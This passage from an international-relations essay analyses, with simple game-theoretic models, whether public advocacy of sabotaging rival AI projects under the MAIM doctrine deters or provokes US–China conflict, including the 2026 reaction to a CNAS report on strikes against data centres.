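In Chicken, refraining is worth 3 − 2*q* and sabotage 4 − 4*q*, so refraining is better only if *q* is above one half. At 0.4 the state prefers sabotage, by 2.4 to 2.2. At 0.6 it prefers to refrain, by 1.8 to 1.6, so the same essays make it more careful by raising *q*. Too little fear is the danger in Chicken, because if both states put *q* at 0.4, both attack and each gets its worst outcome. Each state also has a reason to sound more aggressive than it is, since a rival that believes the threat will hold back.

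In other situations, talk makes no difference. If a state in the stag hunt valued lone sabotage at 4 instead of 2, sabotage would beat restraint by one point whatever *q* was. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which Root used to describe the AI race, and two states playing it would sabotage each other even if nobody had written about sabotage.

Which game the United States and China are in depends largely on whether a state would rather be the only victim of sabotage or have both sides suffer it. With covert cyber operations, being the only victim is probably worse, because the victim falls behind while its rival carries on, whereas two ruined training runs leave the countries roughly level. But missile strikes on each other's territory could lead to nuclear war, which is worse than losing almost any race. So although open talk of bombing shocks people more, it may frighten both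 sides into caution, and open talk of hacking is more likely to lead to the attacks it describes.

An exception is a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to mean permanent subjugation or everybody's death, because it may not think that losing the race is better than war. That government faces a stag hunt at every level of escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues for roughly this view of the stakes, so the paper could make its own talk of strikes more dangerous by persuading people that the view is right.

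The numbers are invented, and the move from 0.4 to 0.6 matters only because it crosses the threshold. If Chinese officials already believe what Mao Ning told reporters, their *q* for American cyber operations may be 0.8 or more, and an essay that raised it to 0.85 would change nothing. It would also be hard to tell how much of any rise essays caused. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race itself to intensify as the technology gets closer to human abilities, and that would frighten both governments whatever anyone published.

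### When an outsider's message does damage

Hendrycks and Yudkowsky don't command any forces, so it is not obvious why either government should revise its beliefs after reading them. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models this kind of speaker. In the model, two leaders each choose an aggressive or a peaceful action. A hawk always chooses aggression, a dove always chooses peace, and a moderate chooses whatever seems best given what he expects the other leader to do. Neither leader knows which kind the other is. An extremist then makes a public statement that requires no sacrifice from him and binds nobody, which economists call cheap talk.

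Baliga and Sjöström mention Ariel Sharon and Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, as real examples of such third parties. Kellogg Insight's *a strategy for peace*, an article from Baliga's business school, traces the idea to discussions about the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war. Baliga and Sjöström found a new example in the Mumbai attack of November 2008, which raised tensions just when Pakistan's president wanted better relations with India.

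The extremist's influence depends on how leaders respond to expected aggression. If each leader becomes more aggressive when he expects aggression, as in the stag hunt, a hawkish extremist can send a message that turns both leaders hawkish and makes conflict more likely. If fear makes them back down, as in Chicken, a hawkish extremist can't manipulate them. A dovish extremist can, but his message makes one leader more peaceful and the other more aggressive.

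This gives critics of MAIM a rigorous version of their complaint for cases where the stag hunt applies, but it assumes that whoever advocates sabotage has inside knowledge of his government. In the model, the extremist's decision to speak is informative because he knows something about his own country's leader that the foreign leader doesn't. A professor who writes about bombing data centres has no such knowledge to reveal. Schmidt, who has advised the American government and knows many of the people in it, might have some, or a foreign intelligence analyst might think he does.

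Also, the hawkish extremist in the model wants a conflict, while most people who write about AI sabotage say they want to prevent one, and there is no reason to doubt them. Their essays can still do harm, because foreign readers respond to what they infer about American policy, whatever the essayist intended. But the essayists have a reason to add reassurances, which a provocateur would leave out. The reception of a 2026 report suggests that many foreign readers never see such reassurances.

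### Who could be attacked first

A rule permitting attacks on whichever country is about to win the AI race would, for now, apply mostly to the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. A single site in Indiana appears to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined. American companies also openly plan for intelligence recursion, the clearest trigger for an attack under MAIM.

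If Beijing adopted MAIM word for word, it could therefore claim a right to act sooner than Washington could. An American strategist who publishes an argument for preventive sabotage also gives that argument to China, which has more immediate use for it. Russia might have even more use for it, because it builds little frontier AI and would lose almost nothing if others applied the rule to it. Vladimir Putin expressed the main premise of MAIM in 2017, eight years before the doctrine had a name, when he told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" and that a monopoly would be undesirable.

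Hendrycks and colleagues accept this exposure, and it is part of their case against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Their position is consistent, but an American government that does want to dominate could easily adopt what the paper says about cyberattacks and ignore what it says about restraint.

Having the most data centres is also a form of protection, because sabotage that stopped a country with a few large sites might only delay one with dozens. The first country that others could claim a right to attack would therefore not necessarily suffer most. The United States could also lose its lead. The Carnegie Endowment calls that lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition, while China is working to close the gap. An American official might reasonably want the rule in place for 2030, even though it mainly threatens American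 companies today.

### How a planning exercise became a call to bomb China

On 27 August 2026 CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, the deputy director of its Indo-Pacific security programme and a former national security staffer in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived or is about to, and considers how it would affect relations between the United States and China. The report is mostly cautious. Stokes doubts that building AGI first would automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence, and might fail.

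He makes nine recommendations, including setting up diplomatic channels with allies and with China, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China has it first. In the recommendation that caused the trouble, he asks the government to run a scenario exercise on when and how it might step in to keep China from building AGI. Neither the executive summary nor the list of recommendations mentions bombing.

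Elsewhere in the report, Stokes considers what a "laggard state" could do about a country that is ahead. Wilkins (2026) quotes several of these passages in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the technology site Futurism. The laggard could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also observes that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions", but warns that bombing them would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French site Developpez.com, includes his judgement that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

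Stokes is imagining that China has made a surprise breakthrough and the United States has fallen behind. Currently China is behind, by a matter of months according to an estimate he cites from the research group Epoch AI. A Chinese strategist could therefore reuse the passage by swapping the names of the countries.

At an online event on Thursday 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this to how earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons and worked back "from the science to the policy implications". The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported his remarks the next day under the headline "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". The article also described his option of preventive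 strikes, which would take place before China had AGI.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, told the newspaper that it would be "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres because of what China might one day do with them, and that an attack could start a war between two nuclear powers. This is the traditional objection to preventive attack, and he made it without referring to the law or to MAIM.

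Other outlets picked up the story, and the wording got stronger:

- **5 September.** The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) brought the Hong Kong headline to readers in Malaysia unchanged.
- **4 September.** Wilkins's headline said it was "time to consider" strikes, and the OECD database of AI hazards said that the think tank "proposes" them.
- **11 September.** WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) told German readers of a "crazy proposal" that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres.
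- **11 September.** Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, turned it into an order and attributed it to a "Former Obama Admin Official".

Fifteen days after the scenario exercise, headlines were using the word "bomb". Stokes had urged agencies to prepare for a possible attack, which is different from recommending one. That distinction and his warnings about war were the first things the headlines left out.

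Several headlines also identified Stokes by a government job he had left about a decade earlier. This made him appear to have inside knowledge of his own leaders, which is what makes an outsider matter in Baliga and Sjöström's model. A headline such as "Think-tank researcher discusses options" would have been more accurate and would have given foreign officials much less reason to worry.

This case is a problem for the argument that open discussion tells rivals precisely where they stand. Stokes was fairly precise, but most foreign readers saw a crude threat from somebody who seemed to speak for the American establishment. Professional analysts in Beijing matter more than TechRadar's readers, and they can download the report and read the caveats, but their political superiors may have an impression closer to that of TechRadar's readers.

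### Condemnation and a threat to retaliate

Chinese media reacted within a day. Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, published *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), which translates roughly as "'Utterly reckless': American think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centres". The article grants that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government, but says that openly discussing military strikes on Chinese data centres still poisons the atmosphere.

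This is close to the charge that Western critics make against MAIM, and it doesn't depend on misrepresenting who Stokes is. The article describes AGI as a technological hypothesis that has not come true, calls the data centres civilian infrastructure, and insists that technological competition is no reason to declare war. It contrasts this with China's stated policy that AI should serve people and that humans must keep control of its military uses.

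The phrase "utterly reckless" in the headline comes from Hartung, an American. Soviet broadcasters in 1950 likewise found their best material in what Americans said. But Guancha also reported that the proposal had met with opposition in Washington, and included Stokes's admission that American intelligence agencies had for decades not been organised to steal technology. When a debate is open, people abroad can hear the objections as well as the threats. If the plan had leaked from a secret office, no public rebuttal would have accompanied it.

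The Shanghai broadcaster Kankan News took a different line in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* ("AI expert: Wild talk of attacking Chinese data centres is because America is getting desperate", 2026), which featured Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Someone who believes the headline will take the talk as bluster from a losing country. He should see less danger in it than in the same words from a confident rival, although desperate countries do sometimes attack.

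The harshest response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. According to *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet SET News, Hu said that if the United States attacked Chinese data centres, China would retaliate beyond the Asia-Pacific region by firing missiles at the American mainland.

Hu's statement is frightening, but he was threatening to retaliate after an attack, which is what deterrence has traditionally meant and what the UN Charter's right of self-defence broadly covers. Under a mirror doctrine, China would instead claim the right to disable an American data centre before anyone had attacked China, because of what the Americans were about to finish there. In the game, Hu's threat gives Americans no reason to raise *q*, their estimate of unprovoked Chinese sabotage. It makes the aftermath of a strike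 look worse, which makes bombing more like a game of Chicken, where fear encourages restraint.

Hu, like Stokes, was also not an official. Stokes, who used to work in the White House, wrote about bombing China, and Hu, who used to edit a party newspaper, replied with talk of missiles. Journalists in both countries reported the exchange as though it were between two governments. A country gives up nothing when its press condemns a strike, so the condemnation is weak evidence of what its leaders would do. As far as it goes, though, it supports the existing rule, because Guancha and Hu both treated a strike on a data centre as an outrage and neither claimed the same right for China.

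### Whether Beijing would write it down

China's official position, which it calls active defence, is that it will not attack unless somebody attacks it first, and Hu's threat fits this. The Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military have pointed out that the position is flexible. China described its border wars against India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979 as counterattacks in self-defence, and some Chinese military texts argue that a political violation of China's sovereignty can count as the enemy's first shot. If Beijing decided to sabotage an American AI project, it could probably use this position to call the sabotage defensive, without borrowing anything from Hendrycks.

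China would also have good reasons not to publish a new doctrine. It condemned the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025, and would find such criticism harder to make if it had claimed a similar right. The foreign governments that made claims like those in the 2002 American security strategy were mostly thinking of militants or weaker neighbours, who are safer to threaten than the United States. A Chinese doctrine aimed at American laboratories would also encourage them to spend more on protecting themselves.

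Chinese leaders may also not believe the premise that superintelligence would be decisive. Stokes concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI researchers that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. A government that expects AI to be useful but not decisive doesn't need a doctrine for stopping a rival's superintelligence, though it might still worry that the Americans believe in such a doctrine. If so, essays like MAIM would affect Beijing mainly by showing it what frightened Americans might do, and much less by giving it ideas.

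Governments rarely answer foreign think tanks, so silence from a foreign ministry would be hard to interpret. If an American president announced the doctrine, silence could look like acceptance, and a Chinese official claiming the same right in response would be a clear example of the imitation that critics predict.

### Copying the conduct without the doctrine

A rival can also interfere with an AI project without offering a doctrine. On the night of 27 August, the day CNAS published Stokes's report, the social media company X described an investigation into suspected Chinese influence operations. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that X had identified 200,000 accounts, about 200 of which were posting in ways that could manipulate the American debate about AI and energy. The posts encouraged Americans to oppose new data centres.

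If the accounts were Chinese, somebody in China was trying to slow American AI cheaply and deniably. This is milder than anything on MAIM's escalation ladder except espionage. It may have achieved very little, because 200 accounts are not many and Americans who live near data centres have their own complaints about the facilities. President Trump blamed China for the anger, but residents who spoke to the South China Morning Post disagreed. The operation did not depend on anyone making sabotage respectable, because influence campaigns are an old practice and their organisers prefer not to explain them publicly.

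The same goes for more violent interference. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm a rival, as Iran did in wartime when it bombed Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

States and writers can use conduct like this to justify more of it, as Stokes does in his own report. He argues that stealing Chinese AGI would be justified "legally and normatively" because China has allegedly stolen so much American intellectual property. His argument rests on what he thinks China has done, and he didn't need a Chinese writer to publish a defence of theft first. A Chinese writer could justify sabotage in the same way by citing Stuxnet, or the intrusions that Mao Ning complained about, and would have a stronger case than one who could only cite an essay.

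Imitation doesn't require public advocacy, which may not even be the most persuasive model to imitate. But public advocacy can supply a general rule, which secret conduct can't, and a general rule is much easier to use against its author.

### Diplomacy in the same weeks

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions. When newspapers were writing about bombing, the two leaders were due to hold talks on AI governance in Washington later in September. Stokes supported this kind of diplomacy but had modest hopes for it. At the online event where he spoke about military options, he said the best case was that both sides would call the talks "constructive".

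Some Chinese scholars were more ambitious. In a publication by CISS, a centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, they argue that AI safety should be an important topic whenever Chinese and American leaders meet. Their reasoning overlaps with the case for MAIM on one point, that instability beginning in one country's AI can spread to others, so no country can manage the danger alone. In response, Hendrycks and colleagues propose threats of sabotage, backed up later by verification if possible, while the Tsinghua scholars propose dialogue.

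In earlier game-theoretic work on the stag hunt, Baliga and Sjöström found that two leaders could reach a peaceful outcome by exchanging non-binding messages, in much the same conditions that let an extremist provoke a fight. Direct contact between governments might therefore undo some of the harm that outsiders cause, provided each government trusts what it hears from the other more than what it reads in the newspapers.

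The outcome of the September talks would be a poor measure of the damage done by Stokes's report or by MAIM, because trade, Taiwan, chip exports and the war with Iran also affected US-Chinese relations, and any of them could spoil a meeting. A request from Chinese negotiators that Washington rule out preventive attacks on data centres would be more revealing, because it would suggest that the talk of sabotage had frightened Beijing. Mazarr wants both countries to make roughly that commitment. If Washington agreed to the request, the talk of sabotage would also have strengthened the rule against preventive attack, as Matthews's speech did in 1950.

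## How stating existing vulnerabilities could make deterrence credible

Defenders of open talk about sabotage argue that the danger exists whether or not anybody mentions it. The United States and China can each reach the other's AI projects with hackers and missiles. If nobody says so, each government has to guess what the other will tolerate, and one that guesses wrong may spend years on a project that its rival then attacks. Both would have been better off if the first government had known what to expect and held back. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore write that states' readiness to sabotage threatening AI projects "must be common knowledge".

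A deterrent can't work if it is completely secret. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The Americans learn about it only after a rogue general has ordered an attack. Green and Long (2017) observe in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that the machine was militarily effective, because it ensured retaliation, but politically useless.

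### Knowing that the other side knows

Threats work by changing what the other side expects. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) points out that people who make threats usually hope not to carry them out, because doing so would hurt them too. They gain only if the other side receives the message and gives way. Someone who can avoid receiving the message may therefore escape the threat.

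Even if both governments know about a vulnerability, it may not be common knowledge between them. Suppose American and Chinese officials all know that China could wreck a large American training run. If the Americans think the Chinese haven't noticed, they will go ahead anyway. If the Chinese think the Americans haven't noticed, they will attribute the run to ignorance and may carry out a small act of sabotage to show them the danger. If the Chinese know that the Americans understand the danger, the run will look like defiance and may provoke a more severe response. An announcement that both governments hear, and see each other hear, would prevent all of these misunderstandings.

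Hendrycks and Khoja say that security analysts in both countries already understand the strategic situation, which raises the question of why anyone needs to publish it. The best reply available to MAIM's proponents is that deterrence requires common knowledge, not just private understanding. But an essay is a poor way to create common knowledge between governments, because neither can tell whether the other's leaders have read it or taken it seriously. Wildeford and Delaney say that MAIM lacks the mutual understanding that nuclear deterrence has, and they doubt that the paper will create it.

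### The decision to race

Suppose a government is deciding whether to race for superintelligence. It values success at *V* = 100, being sabotaged at −*C* = −50, and not racing at 0. It believes that rivals will sabotage the project with probability *s*, and that otherwise the project will succeed. The expected value of racing is then (1 − *s*)*V* − *sC*, so racing is better than not racing if *s* is below *V*/(*V* + *C*), which is two thirds.

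A government that puts *s* at 0.3 expects to gain 70 − 15 = 55, so it races. If it then learns how exposed its data centres are and raises *s* to 0.8, it expects 20 − 40 = −20 and stays out. It avoids an expected loss without anyone launching an attack or building a new weapon. Openly stating vulnerabilities would be a considerable public service if it had this effect.

However, the information may not raise the government's estimate of *s* above two thirds. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects this, he gives about a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. Multiplying the two gives *s* = 0.42, at which racing is worth 58 − 21 = 37. A government with these payoffs would race unless *C* were above about 138, perhaps because it expected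 the sabotage to lead to war. Delaney gives another 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war, which leaves about a 25% chance that this dynamic slows AI development.

Accurate information could also make a government less afraid of sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. It also describes several tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese players covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides' work but didn't stop it. A government that had put *s* at 0.8 might read this, lower its estimate to 0.5 and decide to race after all. People who want to deter a race therefore have a reason to exaggerate how well sabotage works, and readers who know this will discount what they write.

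### If stopping costs as much as being stopped

Rehman and colleagues at RAND made a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its AI development suffers "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because it loses the programme either way. In the model, *C* is then close to 0, so the threshold *V*/(*V* + *C*) is close to 1, and racing is the better choice at any *s* below it.

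| Believed chance of sabotage | Value of racing if *C* = 50 | Value of racing if *C* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55 | 70 |
| 0.8 | −20 | 20 |
| 0.95 | −42.5 | 5 |

A government with nothing to lose will race for a 5% chance of success even if it fully believes the threat, so making the threat more credible doesn't help. Slantchev argues in *Military Threats*, a book on coercion, that a threat works only if the opponent thinks force is likely enough to follow and finds it sufficiently unpleasant compared with giving in.

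Whether *C* is near 0 depends on what a government gives up by not racing. If it has to abandon all advanced AI, the objection is very strong. But MAIM's proponents mainly want to prevent intelligence recursion, and a government that avoids only recursion keeps its data centres, its AI companies and their income. It could also lose some of these if attacked. *C* could therefore be substantial if the forbidden activity is narrow and the attack does broader damage, though an attack that destroys ordinary commercial computing is harder to justify.

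Rivals could raise *C* by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI, as they would at the top of the escalation ladder. MIRI distinguishes this deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, which means convincing a government that its project will fail. The essay concludes that MAIM would probably need punishment to outweigh the attraction of superintelligence, which would make it much more dangerous. Bigger threats are also harder to believe. If *C* rises to 400 but *s* falls to 0.15, racing is worth 85 − 60 = 25, so the government still races.

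The model has not yet included the possibility that the rival is racing too. Suppose the government expects its rival to get superintelligence if it doesn't, and would lose 200 as a result. Staying out is now worth −200 and being sabotaged −250. At *s* = 0.8, racing is worth 20 − 200 = −180, which is still better than staying out. The value of *s* needed to deter the government rises from two thirds to about 0.86. A threat that would stop a government with no competitor may therefore fail to stop one that thinks it is about to lose. To deter such a government, its rival would also have to convince it that the rival was holding back.

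### Slowing a racer and changing its methods

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race at all costs. Such a state would have to protect its project with money that could have gone into research, which would slow it down. Threats aimed at intelligence recursion would also encourage it to use less risky methods.

The point about methods holds even if the objection is right that *C* is near 0. Suppose a state loses nothing by being sabotaged, and can choose between recursion, worth 100 if it succeeds, and a slower method that keeps people in charge, worth 60. If each has a 10% chance of being sabotaged, recursion has an expected value of 90 and the slower method 54. If rivals make clear that they will concentrate their sabotage on recursion, and its chance of being sabotaged rises to 80%, its expected value falls to 20, so the state does better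 with the slower method. It still races, but more slowly and with less risk of losing control. This requires that rivals can tell the methods apart from outside, which the AI Frontiers article on observability suggests will be difficult.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think a racer would reveal its intentions if it hardened its project and rejected demands for transparency after milder sabotage, giving others "ample confirmation" that it was belligerent. This seems too strong. A state that feared an unjustified attack would also protect its data centres, and might refuse inspections because they would help an attacker. Its rivals would learn only that it wanted to prevent sabotage, which they could already have assumed.

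These benefits are more modest than preventing a race. Hendrycks and Khoja add, though, that in practice they don't expect a state to pursue dominance at all costs if it anticipates a robust response. This again depends on whether the state would believe that such a response would come.

### Private writers can inform but not commit

A writer can change a government's estimate of *s* by telling it something it can check, such as how hard it is to put a large data centre underground. A threat, by contrast, is defined in Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes as a pledge to make an opponent worse off if it acts against one's wishes. Slantchev gives three ways to make the pledge credible: giving up some freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and creating a risk that events will get out of control. Hendrycks can't do any of these on behalf of the United States, so a threat from him would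 not be credible.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two main ways governments can show that they are serious. Leaders can tie their hands, usually by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though the ability to do so raises the risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

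Suppose that sabotaging a Chinese project would do the United States 30 units of harm, mostly through the risk of retaliation, and that tolerating the project would do 20. A threat of sabotage isn't believable, because Washington would rather tolerate the project. Now suppose the president has publicly promised to act, and breaking the promise would do another 15 units of harm. Tolerating the project would then do 35 in total, so sabotage becomes the better choice and the threat becomes credible. But if China carries on anyway, the president will order an attack that he would otherwise have avoided.

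An essay doesn't commit a president to act, and US spending on secret cyber weapons is a poor signal of resolve to a rival that can't see it. Advocates might still make the threat more credible indirectly, by persuading voters and legislators that sabotage is justified, so that a president would look weak for doing nothing.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that for MAIM to deter, governments would have to start seeing very large training runs or data centres as acts of war. Currently, people regard AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as "beyond the pale". If Wildeford and Delaney are right, the threat of strikes would become credible partly through normalization, and defenders of MAIM can't easily claim that the threat is credible while denying that their advocacy weakens the norm against them. This applies less to cyberattacks, which Delaney considers already normalized.

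### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

MAIM's threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack may gain nothing by retaliating, whereas a country that sabotages an unfinished superintelligence can still avoid living under its rival's power. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that MAIM depends neither on retaliation nor on anyone identifying the attacker. A government that is frightened enough doesn't need to commit itself to attacking in advance, because it already wants to attack.

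Wildeford and Delaney answer that the other side can deter the sabotage. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration suggested that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering sabotage of an American project would have to weigh the danger of American superintelligence against that of nuclear war, and might prefer to risk superintelligence. The Americans, knowing this, could dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. Delaney adds that China has a history of issuing "final warnings" followed by little action. Mazarr says of both countries that the basic threat "just isn't credible".

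The disagreement depends heavily on how sure each government would be that a rival's superintelligence would lead to subjugation. Most leaders would probably wait for better evidence if they had only a half-finished system to judge by.

### Cyber weapons that can't be shown

Nuclear powers can display their weapons without making them less useful. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square, and knowing about them didn't help anyone stop them. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that cyber weapons are different, because describing a threat in enough detail to prove it is real lets the target repair the weakness, while a vague threat sounds like a bluff. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

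Green and Long describe a similar problem with submarines. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret in case the Soviets made the submarines quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Americans needed years to recover some of their ability to track them. A government can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the Pentagon apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false information about the technology.

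Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it and the adversary would struggle to counter it. By that standard, a government should usually hide a specific way into a rival's AI project, since it may be hard to replace and easy to block. But the government loses almost nothing by pointing out that a large building can be bombed, because the owner can't easily move it.

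MAIM's proponents therefore face a credibility problem with both bombing and cyber sabotage. Governments can easily prove that they are able to bomb a data centre, but it is hard to believe that they would bomb one in a nuclear-armed country. They would be much more willing to use cyber sabotage, but can't easily prove that it would work. Publicly describing data centres as vulnerable doesn't help much with either problem, since the missiles are already well known and nobody outside government can confirm that the cyber weapons work.

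A country's reputation for hacking may partly make up for the lack of proof. Gartzke and Lindsay think the exposure of Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance probably made rivals more wary of the United States. But American officials hadn't intended either disclosure and were angry about both. If Chinese officials already assume that American hackers can get into almost anything, the MAIM paper adds very little to their fear.

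### Whether a vague red line is enough

MAIM's critics object that nobody knows what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that useful rules are often vague. They cite the unstated threshold for an American nuclear response to a cyberattack, and laws that require people to behave "reasonably" without defining the word. Delaney adds that NATO has never said exactly what a Russian drone would have to do to get shot down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would ever shoot.

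No rival has tested the American threshold, but this is weak evidence that the threat deters attacks. War on the Rocks, a defence and security website, gives the example of an imaginary country that threatens a nuclear response to any attack on its infrastructure. If its neighbour then does nothing, the threat may have worked, or the neighbour may never have planned to attack. The American case may even count against MAIM. If vague American threats deter cyberattacks on important infrastructure, they should also deter China from sabotaging American AI projects, which would remove China's side of the mutual threat.

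The comparison with law overlooks the role of courts. A driver can learn what counts as reasonable from thousands of earlier cases, and a judge can settle any dispute. Without a court, the United States and China would each decide for themselves what the other had done wrong.

Gartzke and Lindsay say that "ambiguity does not deter". They mean ambiguity about whether a state is able and willing to act, which lets a weak state pass for a strong one. A state could make both clear without specifying exactly what would trigger action. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" shows how this might work. A state that can't credibly threaten to start a war can still credibly create some risk of one, and its rival may hold back because it doesn't know how far it can safely go.

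Staying well back from the line has to be safe, though. A threat loses credibility unless a country can persuade its enemies that it will punish them when its red lines are crossed "and only when they are crossed", as Lindsay put it in a later paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). In the earlier example, the government faces an 80% chance of sabotage if it races, which makes racing worth −20. If it also faces sabotage with probability *t* when it stays out, because its rival might mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one, staying out is worth −50*t*. Racing is then the better choice once *t* is above 0.4, even though the threat against racing is as strong as before. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, each side was sabotaging the other more or less continuously, so neither could make itself safe through restraint.

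AI makes such mistakes likely. MIRI notes that a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Companies could approach full automation in small steps, none of which is an obvious reason to attack. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could observe these more easily, but countries would have more reason to refuse because they would have to give up some of AI's benefits.

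Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to clarify the line through talks and, if those fail, through mild sabotage. Schelling offers some support for this, having argued that dividing a large threat into small ones and carrying out the first few can make it more believable. But sabotage is a difficult way to communicate, because the rival has to discover it, work out who did it and guess correctly which activity it was supposed to stop.

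### From threats to inspections

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". Governments won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and respond to cheating. They also won't rush to build inspection systems without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage gives them one. A state that doesn't want rivals to sabotage its data centres may let them check where its chips are, or allow AI-assisted inspections, to show that nothing alarming is going on.

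MIRI considers this circular. Governments are supposed to obtain transparency by threatening to attack dangerous projects, but without transparency they can't tell which projects are dangerous. They could instead threaten something else unless the rival opens its projects to inspection, but MIRI regards this as a kind of blackmail that states have good reason to resist. Any information obtained this way would also need very careful checking.

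The Cold War offers MAIM's proponents some encouragement. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of each other's missile sites, partly because of nuclear deterrence. But that was 38 years after the first Soviet bomb and followed several frightening crises, whereas MAIM's proponents hope to keep the situation stable for "some years". RAND, in a newsletter about a paper on the race to AGI, says that cooperation between the United States and China will take deliberate diplomacy.

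Verification may also have to come earlier in the sequence. Delaney thinks a MAIM regime would last only if states could verify one another's compliance, since each would otherwise be tempted to break out first. If so, diplomats would have to negotiate verification while both sides were still threatening each other.

### What advocacy adds

Much of the benefit that defenders claim could come from simply describing existing vulnerabilities. A technical report on how exposed AI projects are would let a government correct its estimate of *s* without recommending that anyone attack. The MAIM paper mixes description with recommendation, and one of its defenders, replying to Wildeford and Delaney online, conceded that it could have separated them more clearly.

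Foreign governments can learn from a public recommendation of sabotage, but not from a technical report, that some prominent Americans would support it. If the American threat isn't credible because everyone expects Washington to back down, this could help a little. But the signal is unreliable, because Schmidt's opinion is only weak evidence of what a president would do, and a headline writer in another country may present it as government policy. Frightening Beijing in this way could lead to caution or to an earlier attack, depending on which of the sabotage games the two countries are playing.

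Official talks would do most of this better. Common knowledge between two governments doesn't require anyone else to know, so two delegations meeting privately can create it more reliably than a widely read essay can. They can ask each other questions, discuss particular activities, and perhaps even prove what they can do. A writer in War on the Rocks suggests that a state could privately tell a rival's leaders about one flaw in their systems. The state would no longer be able to use that flaw, but the leaders would take its other claims more seriously.

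In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, MAIM's proponents also suggest such talks, with governments using official and unofficial meetings to tell each other which kinds of AI work worry them most. An essay might help start these meetings, particularly if officials have been avoiding the subject.

A threat made in closed talks doesn't commit a leader to carrying it out, since voters can't punish a president for abandoning a threat they never heard. That is a disadvantage if credibility is the main problem, but secrecy makes it easier for the threatened side to give way. Wildeford and Delaney worry that an American president who slowed down in response to a Chinese threat would appear to be submitting to blackmail. Delaney suggests that he could say he was acting on his own safety concerns, which would be much harder if China had made the threat in public.

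Private writers are most persuasive when they warn their own government, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they argue against an American "Manhattan Project". Such a warning can persuade even though the writers command no forces, and officials can check it against their own intelligence. This warning is the part of their case that is easiest to justify making public.

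## How the same statements could prompt hardening, secrecy or an earlier attack

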